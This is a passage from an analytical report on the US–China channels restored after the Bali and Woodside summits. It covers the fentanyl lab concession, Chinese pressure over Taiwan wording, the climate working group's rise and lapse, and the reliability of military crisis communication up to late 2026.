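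China removed Li in October 2023, and his post was still empty when Biden and Xi met. His departure may have cleared the way for the military talks, since Beijing no longer had to drop a public demand to resume them, but the only evidence for this is the timing. China is unlikely to have dismissed a defense minister for the sake of a meeting with the Pentagon, and it had its own reasons to want a successful summit.

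### What China asked for on Taiwan

Taiwan came up at every stage of the preparations. The usual American position is that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence, opposes changes to the status quo by either side and expects a peaceful settlement. Sullivan repeated it in Vienna and Blinken in Beijing. China wanted the assurance again, and Washington could give it without conceding much because it was existing policy.

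At Woodside, Xi and his aides asked the United States to go further and say "We oppose Taiwan independence", according to Reuters' *China's Xi pressed Biden to alter language on Taiwan* (2024), which cites two American officials familiar with the conversation. A government that does not support independence can still accept any outcome Beijing and Taipei reach peacefully, including independence, which a government that opposes it has ruled out. Officials from two other governments in the region told Reuters they would read the new wording as a sign of weaker American support for Taiwan's defense.

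Washington declined, and Xi's aides kept asking for months. Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* reports that Xi also called on Biden to stop selling weapons to Taiwan, and the White House readout contains no promise to do so. China had suspended the military channels over Taiwan, but it reopened them without insisting on a new American position on the island.

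China made the same request of Trump's administration in 2025, privately asking it to declare that it "opposes" independence, according to Bloomberg's *Xi Pushes Trump to Oppose Taiwan Independence in Major Shift* (2025). After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that he did not want anyone to declare independence "because the United States is backing us". In Xinhua's *Experts* (2026), Wang Yi presented the American attitude as the "impression coming out of the summit", which is much weaker than a promise. DW (2026) reported that Trump said nothing had changed.

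Xi first asked Trump in public to oppose Taiwan independence at the White House on 24 September 2026. He urged Trump to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", according to Gan and Jiang's *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (2026). The phrase "adhere to" implied that this was already American policy, which it was not. The White House's fact sheet on the visit does not mention Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

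When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. This was still the old wording, three years after Woodside, and Beijing had good reason to publish the stronger wording if Trump had used it.

Trump may have given China something more valuable than wording by delaying arms sales to Taiwan. Congress approved a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defenses for Taiwan in January 2026, but as of November he had not given final approval. He has said the package could serve as a "negotiating chip" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). That remark shows he was willing to trade the weapons, but not what he wanted in return or that any of the channels created in 2026 depended on the delay, so the exchange is an inference.

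### Did Washington pay for talks it already had?

Members of Congress objected to the laboratory deal before it was made. On 1 August 2023 Michael McCaul, Young Kim, Mike Gallagher and other House Republicans wrote to Blinken and Raimondo that China was "using American lives as a bargaining chip" and had a duty to act against fentanyl ingredients without preconditions (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). Later that month McCaul, Kim and Gallagher joined Senator Bill Hagerty in a broader complaint, writing that China had for years "dangled working groups" in front of American officials as though agreeing to talk were a concession (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul & Lawmakers Urge Commerce Secretary Raimondo*, 2023).

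After the removal, Hagerty and Senators Marsha Blackburn, Katie Britt and J.D. Vance asked Raimondo to put the institute back on the list. They wanted Washington to lift sanctions only after China had stopped the trade, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023). The South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis* reports that Representative Cory Mills called the deal a "dangerous precedent" at Axelrod's hearing. He asked whether Washington would also take Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, off the blacklist if China offered help on climate change. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, accepted that fentanyl was a grave threat but told Ching that the treatment of the Uyghurs mattered as well.

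The administration defended the military talks by pointing to the risk of an accident. "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity," Austin said in Singapore, as quoted in BenarNews' *US defense secretary ‘deeply concerned’ about China’s unwillingness to engage*. Biden said after Woodside that a lack of military contact is "how accidents happen". Shortly before that summit, in October 2023, the Pentagon had released images and videos of 15 recent cases of what it called coercive and risky Chinese behavior toward American aircraft. A week later, a Chinese fighter made what the US military called an unsafe intercept of a B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. These incidents are a good reason to want the talks, but they would not justify unlimited concessions to get them. There is no documented concession for the military channels.

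The officials' case on drugs rested on the number of deaths. Axelrod overstated that number when he told the subcommittee that fentanyl was killing more than 100,000 Americans a year. The House Republicans' own letter put all overdose deaths at about 105,000 in the year to October 2021 and attributed 66 percent of them, or roughly 70,000, to synthetic opioids. Even at the lower figure, a small reduction through Chinese cooperation would be worth far more than keeping American equipment out of one police institute. Axelrod also said that the department would keep monitoring what China did.

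The critics were right that Washington made a concession after saying it wouldn't. In May 2023 the official who briefed reporters on the Vienna talks said that "we don't see dialogue as something that you get through concessions". Six months later the administration made one, and its own officials explained that China would not otherwise have cooperated. The administration could reply that the concession was for police action against chemical suppliers rather than for dialogue, but the deal also included a working group.

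Mills's broader warning has less support. If one concession had led to others, they would most likely have appeared in chip controls, the sanctions on Li or the wording on Taiwan. Washington tightened the chip controls and left the other two unchanged. It may have made concessions by choosing not to act, which would leave little public record. A reporter on the Vienna call asked about a report that the State Department had held back export controls on Huawei and sanctions over the Uyghurs after the balloon incident. The official neither confirmed nor denied it and referred the question to the State Department. If the report was accurate, Washington may have been making concessions to secure talks well before Woodside.

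The argument over the institute continued after Biden left office. In August 2025 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked Trump's Commerce Department to blacklist it again, saying that Biden had removed it in exchange for "false promises", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar, Senator Rick Scott Call on Commerce Department* (2025). The institute was still off the list, although Vance had been vice president for almost seven months and the committee that decides listings could have restored it by majority vote.

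## Climate talks after Bali

The climate talks reopened a year before Washington took the police laboratory off its blacklist, and there is no record of a similar bargain to restart them. Both governments still wanted to talk about climate change, which made the climate channel the easiest of the eight to restore. It was the first of the restored channels to lapse, after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

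Before the suspension, the talks depended heavily on John Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, who had known each other for more than two decades. At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, they issued a joint declaration in which both countries agreed to cut methane, a potent greenhouse gas, and set up a working group. The group had produced nothing concrete by the time China suspended the talks, according to Byford Tsang, an analyst at the climate think tank E3G.

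### Informal contacts in Egypt

Kerry and Xie stayed in touch during the suspension, and both attended the UN climate conference COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2022. *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman, 2022) reported that they met at least three times in the first few days, including beside the main hall and in a nearby VIP room. Kerry said, "I stand ready to negotiate," but described the conversations as informal.

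On 12 November, Kerry said that he and Xie were talking without agendas, notes or decisions, and that they needed a signal from their presidents in Bali to do more (Climate Home News, *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*). This meant the envoys could exchange views, but they could not commit their governments or give their staff anything to carry out. Kerry had already said in October that the decision to resume formal talks would have to come from Biden and Xi (Schonhardt, 2022, *Biden’s thaw with China could shape the climate talks*).

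### What the two governments published in Bali

Biden and Xi met on 14 November and issued no joint statement. According to the White House readout, they agreed to "empower key senior officials to maintain communication and deepen constructive efforts" on climate change, the world economy, health and food security. They also encouraged progress through "existing mechanisms", including joint working groups, which the White House did not name.

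The Chinese version was narrower. In *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the only agreement on climate was to work jointly for the success of COP27. The conference was due to end four days after the meeting, and the agreement, read literally, did not extend beyond it. Xi did include climate change among the problems the two countries should tackle together. The presidents also agreed to make good use of "the China-U.S. joint working group", but the ministry did not indicate that this meant the one on climate.

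Neither text mentions or lifts the August suspension. S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) noted that China had not explicitly announced climate talks beyond the conference. Tsang also noted that no one had officially ended the suspension, though he thought both sides had accepted that senior officials should talk through existing groups, including the climate working group. Climate Home News' *Cop27 bulletin* was more cautious, concluding that the working group was not automatically back but that Kerry and Xie could now hold formal talks in Egypt.

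The vagueness may have suited Beijing, which could resume the talks without announcing a retreat over Taiwan. In the Chinese readout, Biden gives only the usual American assurances about the island.

On 15 November, the US and Chinese climate envoys talked for about 45 minutes in the Chinese delegation's offices (Jordans, Chan and Borenstein, *Envoys from the U.S. and China, the world's top polluters, meet*, 2022). When a reporter asked Kerry the next day whether formal talks had resumed, he replied, "Yes, we are talking" (CNN, *Formal climate talks between US and China have resumed at UN summit*, 2022).

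On 19 November, Xie confirmed to reporters that he and Kerry would continue "formal conversations, including face-to-face meetings" after COP27, according to Al-Monitor's *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks* (2022). This went further than his government's readout because it covered the period after the conference. It is still reasonable to date the restoration to 14 November, 101 days after the suspension, since the envoys changed the status of their talks as soon as the presidents had met.

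### From Beijing to Sunnylands

Kerry did not go to Beijing until 16 July 2023, eight months after Bali. By then the balloon incident had disrupted relations again. He and Xie met there for four days, then met again from 4 to 7 November at Sunnylands, the California estate where Xi had met Barack Obama in 2013. A week later they published the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (USC US-China Institute, 2023), which opens by recalling the presidents' meeting in Bali.

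The two governments decided to "operationalize" the working group, which had existed on paper since Glasgow. The two climate envoys would lead it together, with officials from the relevant ministries. It would exchange information on policies and technology, find joint projects, and evaluate whether the two countries were carrying out their joint statements. The main commitments were these:

| Subject | Commitment | Date |
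|---|---|---|
| Methane | Begin technical cooperation at once; develop reduction targets or actions for each country's 2035 climate plan | 2035 plans |
| Renewable energy | Support the G20's effort to triple global capacity; speed up construction at home to replace coal, oil and gas | 2030 |
| Carbon capture | Aim for at least five large cooperative projects each | 2030 |
| National climate targets | Cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases | 2035 plans |
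| Forests | Advance efforts to halt and reverse forest loss | 2030 |
| States, provinces and cities | Hold a high-level event | First half of 2024 |

These commitments are looser than they appear. Both countries promised to support a global effort to triple renewable capacity, but neither promised to triple its own, and the carbon capture projects were only an aim. In *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, Li Shuo found no groundbreaking domestic commitment from either side of the kind in the Obama-era joint statements. He blamed limited political room in both countries and the state of their relations.

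He did see progress from China on two points. Beijing had been ambiguous about the scope of its future climate targets, but now accepted that they would cover all greenhouse gases and the whole economy. It had also promised only that its carbon emissions would peak before 2030. At Sunnylands it was willing for the first time to discuss how far emissions from power plants might fall after the peak, within the 2020s.

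The statement also set out in detail what the two largest emitters wanted from COP28, the UN climate conference that opened in Dubai about two weeks later. Li Shuo called such prior agreement "insurance" for the conference, although it left many disputes for other countries to settle. Similar cooperation had helped produce the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which countries set their own targets for limiting global warming.

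### The working group under new envoys

Kerry and Xie chaired the working group's first meeting, held by video on 12 January 2024. Senior officials from China's planning commission, environment ministry and energy administration took part, according to China Daily's *Liu Zhenmin appointed as China's new special envoy for climate change* (2024). The newspaper described the meeting as a way to implement the presidents' consensus at Woodside, although the envoys had announced the day before that summit that they would start the group.

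Liu Zhenmin soon replaced Xie, and John Podesta, a White House adviser, took over from Kerry. According to The Standard's *Beijings climate chief to visit US*, the strong relationship between Kerry and Xie had kept climate talks going while broader relations broke down. If the channel had depended on that relationship, it should have faltered in 2024.

The climate talks continued when Podesta hosted Liu in Washington on 8 and 9 May, after a brief first meeting in Berlin. They planned a second summit on methane and other gases for COP29 in Azerbaijan that November, and agreed to help build the capacity to measure and reduce such emissions, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. The two sides would also hold more technical exchanges on the US aim of getting all its electricity from clean sources by 2035 and China's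 aim of reducing its coal use during its next five-year plan. They scheduled the promised event for states, provinces and cities for 29 and 30 May in Berkeley, California, within the deadline.

Liu then hosted Podesta in Beijing from 4 to 6 September. They discussed how each country was carrying out its 2030 target and preparing its 2035 one, according to *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (Gao and Gao, 2024). Xinhua, which published the article, called this the group's second meeting, so it evidently did not count the January video conference.

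The group met three times in eight months and continued through a change of leadership on both sides, but it is harder to show that it reduced emissions. The commitments due in 2024 were mostly to hold meetings and exchange information. Those that would have affected power plants, forests or methane leaks were not due until 2030 or later, and within months of the Beijing session the US government had lost interest in checking on them.

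### After January 2025

Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, as it had in his first term. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to CGTN. His administration had stopped taking part in climate diplomacy long before then. In its first weeks, American officials missed at least four international climate meetings, the Centre for Climate Reporting and the Guardian found. The administration also kept government scientists from a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. One of them, Katherine Calvin, co-chaired a group preparing the panel's next assessment, according to Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*.

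The US–China working group lapsed, apparently without either government announcing its end. There was no dispute over it and no list of countermeasures. Climate envoys from both countries have to lead it together, so it cannot meet without one from Washington. Liu has said that he has had no interaction with the Trump administration, according to AllMind's *China Climate Chief*. This short summary by a market-news service is weaker evidence than the interview itself, but his other statements are consistent with it. At the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, he condemned the "bad example" set by the absent United States (Weise 2025, *China's top envoy blasts EU climate goals and Trump's 'bad example'*).

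Trump and Xi have not revived the climate talks in their meetings. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), on their meeting in South Korea, lists results beginning with fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and semiconductors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on the May summit in Beijing, does not mention climate change. Neither do the eight results of the September summit that Xinhua published, though they include the two countries' alliance in the Second World War and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

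The presidents talked about energy instead, mostly fossil fuels. In Beijing they discussed Chinese purchases of American energy, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested could come from Alaska, according to Chandrasekhar (2026) in *DeBriefed 15 May 2026*. In September China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That is about 2 percent of China's annual coal imports, so the deal will do little to change how much coal it burns. Still, less than three years earlier the two governments had promised to speed up the replacement of coal.

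In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration. In the second point, the three countries plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention climate. It gives no amounts or dates, and analysts doubted China would act on it soon, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026).

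### A channel that one president does not want

China halted the talks in 2022 over Taiwan, while both presidents still wanted to cooperate on climate. A meeting between them could therefore restore the talks by removing an obstacle unrelated to climate. Trump is now using the presidential authority that made reopening possible to keep the talks closed. He objects to climate cooperation itself, and no agreement about Taiwan, trade or sanctions would remove that objection.

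The talks have also lost their value as leverage. Suspending them hurt Biden because he wanted them, but Trump would lose nothing he values if Beijing suspended them. Beijing could in principle have made something Trump wanted, such as its purchases of farm goods, conditional on a climate dialogue, but there is no sign that it tried.

Xi may have decided that climate talks were not worth asking for. On the eve of the May summit, a commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily argued that climate change required "coordinated efforts and cooperation" between the two countries, according to Carbon Brief's *China/US discuss energy*. But Belinda Schaepe of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group, told Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* that Xi did not bring up climate at all during his September visit to the United States. She took this to mean that China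 was looking for partners elsewhere. She can't know everything the two presidents discussed in private, but the published results support her account.

China has found other partners. Its environment minister opened a new annual climate dialogue with Britain in London on 16 June 2025 (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing 26 June 2025*, 2025). A climate working group with France met for the first time on 20 May 2026 (French Foreign Ministry, *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges*, 2026). On the same day, within a week of Trump's visit to Beijing, China was one of 141 countries that voted for a UN resolution on states' climate obligations, while the United States was one of eight that voted against it (Council on Foreign Relations, *China and Climate*, 2026). A month later, the Chinese environment minister told a meeting in Brussels that the UN process would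 not stop or slow down "because of the absence of individual countries" (AsiaOne, *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says*, 2026).

The working group lapsed even though it had ministries, a work program and a record of regular meetings. This suggests that a channel needs both presidents to care about its subject, or at least not to mind it. The lapse does not show that channels between Washington and Beijing are especially fragile, because Trump withdrew from climate diplomacy with everyone, while he kept the military talks with China and agreed to new ones on AI.

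How much the world lost is uncertain. Carbon Brief reports that the International Energy Agency expects China's energy emissions to fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035 under existing policies, which China adopted for its own reasons. The loss may be greater in the UN negotiations, where the two countries had used their talks to settle some differences in advance. COP31 ended in November 2026 without a formal pact. No one can say whether a joint American and Chinese position would have produced one, since other countries had disputes of their own.

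Some contact continues outside the federal government. Xie and Kerry, both out of office, were still speaking in early 2025, and Kerry told Xie that many American governors and mayors remained committed to climate action, according to Energy Connects' *China's Envoy Sees Climate Fight Advancing Even Without US*. Liu said in the podcast *Partners in Action (II)* that China's cooperation with California was going well. States can share experience with Chinese provinces, but they cannot set a national target or negotiate for the United States at the UN. Liu expects the dialogue between the two governments to resume under the next US administration, whichever party wins, according to AllMind. That administration would have to appoint an envoy and decide whether to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which both countries had promised at Sunnylands to carry out.

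## Military talks after Woodside

China kept the military channels shut for 467 days, more than four times as long as the climate talks, but unlike the climate talks, they survived the change of president in Washington after they reopened. American and Chinese officers were still meeting in November 2026, and their militaries had promised to sign a new memorandum on handling crises. It is much less certain that a Chinese officer would answer an American call after a collision.

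### Why Bali was too early

When Biden and Xi met in Bali, the suspension was 101 days old. China had cut the military talks to punish Washington for Pelosi's visit, and restoring them so soon, without a concession from Washington on Taiwan, would have made the punishment look weak. Climate talks were easier to restore because a UN conference was already under way and both governments had business there.

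This argument from timing is an inference, but it fits how China has treated military contacts for decades. Isaac Kardon, then a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, described the pattern in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). Beijing withholds the contacts to show displeasure over something else, then offers to resume them as a "concession" and trades them for other political aims. He thought Woodside followed this pattern exactly.

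It is hard to identify what China received in return. Kardon's co-author Yukon Huang, like Zhao, points to the economy, and adds that a disappointing recovery had weakened Xi's standing at home. At the time of the Bali summit in 2022, China had not yet lifted its pandemic controls, so that disappointment was still to come. A successful summit was probably worth more to Xi in 2023 than in 2022, and he could offer the military talks there.

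Events between the two summits also made an earlier reopening less likely. After the balloon incident of February 2023, Lloyd Austin tried to reach Wei Fenghe, then China's defense minister, over the Defense Telephone Link. Wei refused the call, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere", as Freeman and McFarland recount. In Singapore that June, Austin got only a brief exchange with Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, at a dinner, The Express Tribune reported.

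### From the agreement to the first meetings

After Woodside, the White House listed four kinds of military contact that the two sides had agreed to resume: "high-level" communication between the two militaries, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), the maritime safety (MMCA) meetings, and telephone conversations between theater commanders. The last three are the three military channels China said it was halting in August 2022. China had never announced an end to high-level communication, but it had "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of calls and meetings between ministers and senior officers, in the Pentagon's words (quoted by Huang and colleagues).

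The four military channels the presidents approved started at different times. The usual chronology begins with a call between senior officers in December 2023, followed by the first safety meeting in April 2024.

| Channel | First use after Woodside | Time since the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officers | Call, December 2023 | About 1 month |
| DPCT | Two-day meeting at the Pentagon, January 2024 | About 2 months |
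| MMCA meetings | April 2024 | About 5 months |
| Defense ministers | Call, April 2024; meeting, May 2024 | About 5 and 6 months |
| Theater commanders | Video call, 9 September 2024 | Almost 10 months |

*Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes Austin's April call with China's new defense minister, Dong Jun, as one of many between officials of the two countries. When the ministers met the following month, Dong told Austin that the two countries should hold to "non-conflict and non-confrontation", Semafor reported. A Chinese spokesman called the talks "positive, practical and constructive" but warned that one meeting could not resolve every dispute. The ministers also planned to convene a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024)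 reports that Dong declined to meet Austin again that November, the first breakdown in a year.

The call between theater commanders came last, although they most directly oversee the ships and aircraft that might collide. Chinese caution may explain the delay. Policy officials can discuss relations in general terms, but a theater commander on a call might have to answer for what his own pilots did last week. A more mundane explanation is that the commanders had rarely or never spoken this way before, so their staffs had to set up a new arrangement, while the other channels could resume under existing ones.

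The call was also only part of what the presidents had approved. Admiral Paparo spoke to the general in charge of the Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. The Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, would matter more in a crisis over the island, the one both governments fear most.

### Scheduled talks and crisis calls

China's good attendance at scheduled military meetings since 2024 is weak evidence of how it would handle a crisis call. Officers can prepare for a scheduled meeting for weeks. They collect the dates and details of recent encounters, clear their complaints with their superiors, and go home without having agreed to anything unexpected. In a crisis, someone with enough authority to give a meaningful answer has to respond within minutes or hours, on incomplete information.

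In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a former admiral, called China's foreign ministry, which took 12 hours to answer him, according to Freeman and McFarland.

In such a case, a phone call in the first hours could establish whether the crew was alive and let the Chinese side know whether American ships moving toward the island were coming to search for survivors or to fight. At a safety meeting months later, the two sides could only review the maneuver and perhaps agree on a wider distance between aircraft, which might prevent the next collision. The agreement behind those meetings was three years old when the 2001 collision happened, and it did not prevent it.

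Scheduled talks are also likely to stop after an accident, when officers have the most to discuss. Freeman and McFarland find, in cases going back to 1999, that China generally suspends both urgent communication and routine military contacts in a crisis.

| Crisis | What the Americans tried | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Bill Clinton called Jiang Zemin, China's leader | Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts |
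| EP-3 collision, 2001 | The ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
| Seizure of a US underwater drone, 2016 | The US Navy radioed the Chinese ship | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| Chinese fear of a US attack, 2020 | General Mark Milley used the Defense Telephone Link | His counterpart took the call |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Austin and Milley tried to reach their counterparts | Neither succeeded |
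| Chinese balloon, 2023 | Austin used the Defense Telephone Link | The defense minister refused the call |

This record is poor, though the telephone link's part in it is slightly better than it first appears. The two militaries didn't agree to set up the link until 2008, so it played no part in 1999 or 2001, and the Americans seem not to have used it in 2016. That leaves one success in 2020 and two failures since. Freeman and McFarland point out that in 2020 Beijing thought an American attack might be imminent and apparently welcomed an explanation. In 2023 it faced an embarrassing dispute but no danger of war.

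If that distinction holds, the link could work when China fears an attack and fail after an ordinary accident. That would be better than the failures suggest, since a war scare is more dangerous than an accident. But the evidence for the distinction is a single successful call, made before anyone had fired a shot. After a fatal collision, Chinese leaders might be both frightened and angry.

American hopes for such links draw heavily on the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and later used it dozens of times. Two Chinese scholars whom Freeman and McFarland cite explain why Beijing might not follow this example. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing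 puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassuring Washington.

Some Chinese military writing suggests a less defensive reason to avoid a quick, reassuring phone call. It treats a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain leverage, and such a call would give up some of that advantage. However, published essays are not orders, and an officer who argues for exploiting crises may be more careful in a real one.

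Kardon called it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would answer a call, and thought that even if it did, another collision like the one in 2001 would be nearly impossible to de-escalate. Washington insists on flying and sailing wherever international law allows, while Beijing claims jurisdiction over nearly all the sea and airspace along its periphery, and officers cannot resolve that disagreement by talking. He may have overstated the danger, since the two countries had the same disagreement in 2001 and communicated slowly, yet settled the matter without fighting. But their forces now meet far more often, so either side would have more ships and aircraft nearby to send there.

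### Who can answer in Beijing

A crisis call also needs a particular person at the other end, and China has replaced its defense ministers quickly. Wei, who refused Austin's call in February 2023, left office a month later. Li served seven months. After Woodside, USIP questioned how effective the restored channels would be, because Li's vacant post suggested wider trouble in the Chinese military that could limit serious exchange. Wei and Li have both since received suspended death sentences, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026).

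Removing a Chinese defense minister disrupts the chain of command less than his title suggests, because he represents the armed forces to foreigners but does not command them. On a call with an American counterpart, he would have to consult others before promising anything. Turnover still does some harm, because a US defense secretary who has met the minister several times can better judge whether he is bluffing or only reading out a statement.

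The convictions of two ministers may also make other officers more cautious. Neither conviction had any known connection to the man's dealings with Americans, but a purge makes any mistake more dangerous, and unauthorized contact with foreigners was already risky. An officer who gets an unexpected call from the Pentagon at night has good reason not to answer until he has orders.

China has also sent less senior delegates to the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, Asia's main annual meeting of defense ministers. Austin met Wei there in 2022, and Dong spoke there in 2024. In 2025 a rear admiral from China's National Defense University led the delegation. In 2026 the university sent a major general who teaches there, along with Cui Tiankai, a retired diplomat, Beijing Bulletin reports. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, spoke at the 2026 meeting, but no Chinese officer of comparable rank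 was present.

The removals have disrupted the scheduled talks less, because the officers who attend carry instructions from above and a replacement can carry the same ones. Major General Ye Jiang, a deputy director of the military's international cooperation office, represented China at the 19th round of the DPCT in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025, according to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* from the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The talks are supposed to be annual, but this round came about fifteen months after the previous one.

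Washington changes personnel too. *Claims Hegseth 'on verge of losing job' raise questions* (The Star, August 2026) reported that Trump was losing patience with Hegseth over the stalled war in Iran. A new secretary would have to build a relationship with the Chinese minister from the beginning. Turnover at the top matters less on the American side, where more people at lower levels may have authority to act in real time, as Freeman and McFarland note. Some of them also stay for years. Xanthi Carras, who went to Beijing in October 2023 to try to restart military contact, was leading the American side of the crisis talks three years later.

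### The unsigned memorandum

Trump's administration began asking for more military channels soon after his meeting with Xi in South Korea in 2025. Hegseth and Dong met in Malaysia and spoke by phone, and in early November Hegseth announced that they would set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported this as an agreement to reestablish military communication, although the regular talks had never stopped. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect. They could point to many precedents: a presidential phone link in 1998, the defense link in 2008, two memoranda in 2014, video calls in 2015, a line for cybercrime in 2016 and a crisis working group in 2020.

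At the DPCT in December, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told Ye again that his department wanted wider contacts. The following July, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, received Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat. Five days later, at the Chinese embassy's celebration of the Chinese army's anniversary, Smith called communication between the militaries "stronger than it has been in years", Robson (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. Smith credited Hegseth with repairing a "once broken" channel. Contact had grown, but the policy talks, safety meetings and ministers' meetings had all resumed under Biden.

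Paul Buchanan, a security analyst, gave Robson another explanation. He thought Trump had shown resolve by accepting the costs of a trade war, and could then offer better military relations from a position of strength. The order of events gives this little support, since the military channels had reopened before Trump returned to office and escalated the trade war in 2025. At the embassy, Ambassador Xie Feng welcomed the improvement and listed four "red lines" for Washington, including Taiwan.

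By September, officials were discussing what to announce when Xi visited Washington, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). The result was a promise that the two militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They would also keep searching for the remains of American soldiers in China.

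The Chinese release listed this promise separately from the presidents' own agreements. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists eight points of consensus between Trump and Xi, including AI and a panda loan, and then adds the memorandum "in addition to" them, as something the militaries had agreed. This may be only a matter of drafting, but in a system where officials rely on the leaders' consensus for protection, it could leave the memorandum with weaker backing than the eight points.

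Neither government has published a draft of the memorandum. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to the Associated Press report for ABC News. The memorandum might create a new line, require each side to answer within a certain time, or largely repeat what the two militaries promised in 2014. Only a required response time would deal directly with unanswered calls.

Five weeks after the summit, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Carras led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of a bureau in the international cooperation office, led the Chinese side. The two sides agreed that practical measures to reduce risk were important and discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks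 in Washington* (2026), which draws on the Pentagon's account. That account does not mention the memorandum.

The Pentagon describes the group as annual, but China counted this meeting as the group's fourth. If the Chinese count starts with the first session in October 2020, the group has met four times in six years. Wang's rank also limits what the group can settle. A senior colonel can exchange proposals and work on wording, but only the top leadership could let Chinese officers answer a crisis call without asking permission first.

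On 13 November, a reporter asked China's defense ministry about military contacts, citing signs that the US defense secretary and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit China. Chen Xi, the ministry's spokesperson, did not confirm either visit or give a date for the memorandum, and said only that the two sides "maintained coordination on dialogues at different levels", in the statement Global Times carried.

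Two days later, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) reported that disagreements inside the US administration were delaying negotiators, who were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The article, in the Russian magazine Profile, summarizes a South China Morning Post report that relied on unnamed sources, so the evidence is thin. If the report is correct, the usual roles have changed, because for most of the past two decades Washington has asked for crisis channels and Beijing has hesitated.

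The word "prevention" may be part of the difficulty. China-US Focus contrasts American "crisis management", which needs open lines of communication when an encounter goes wrong, with Chinese "crisis prevention". For Beijing, prevention means fewer American operations near China and American forces farther from its coast. The group was called the Crisis Communications Working Group when it began in 2020, and both governments now add "prevention" to the name. Some officials in Washington could reasonably worry that a text on prevention would give Beijing grounds to object to every patrol. Nobody involved has publicly confirmed that this is the dispute.

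Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. They agreed to draw up an action plan for relations as a whole, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the memorandum. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) does not report any military result either. By early December neither government had announced signing the memorandum. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami that month, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies, which gives the negotiators another deadline.

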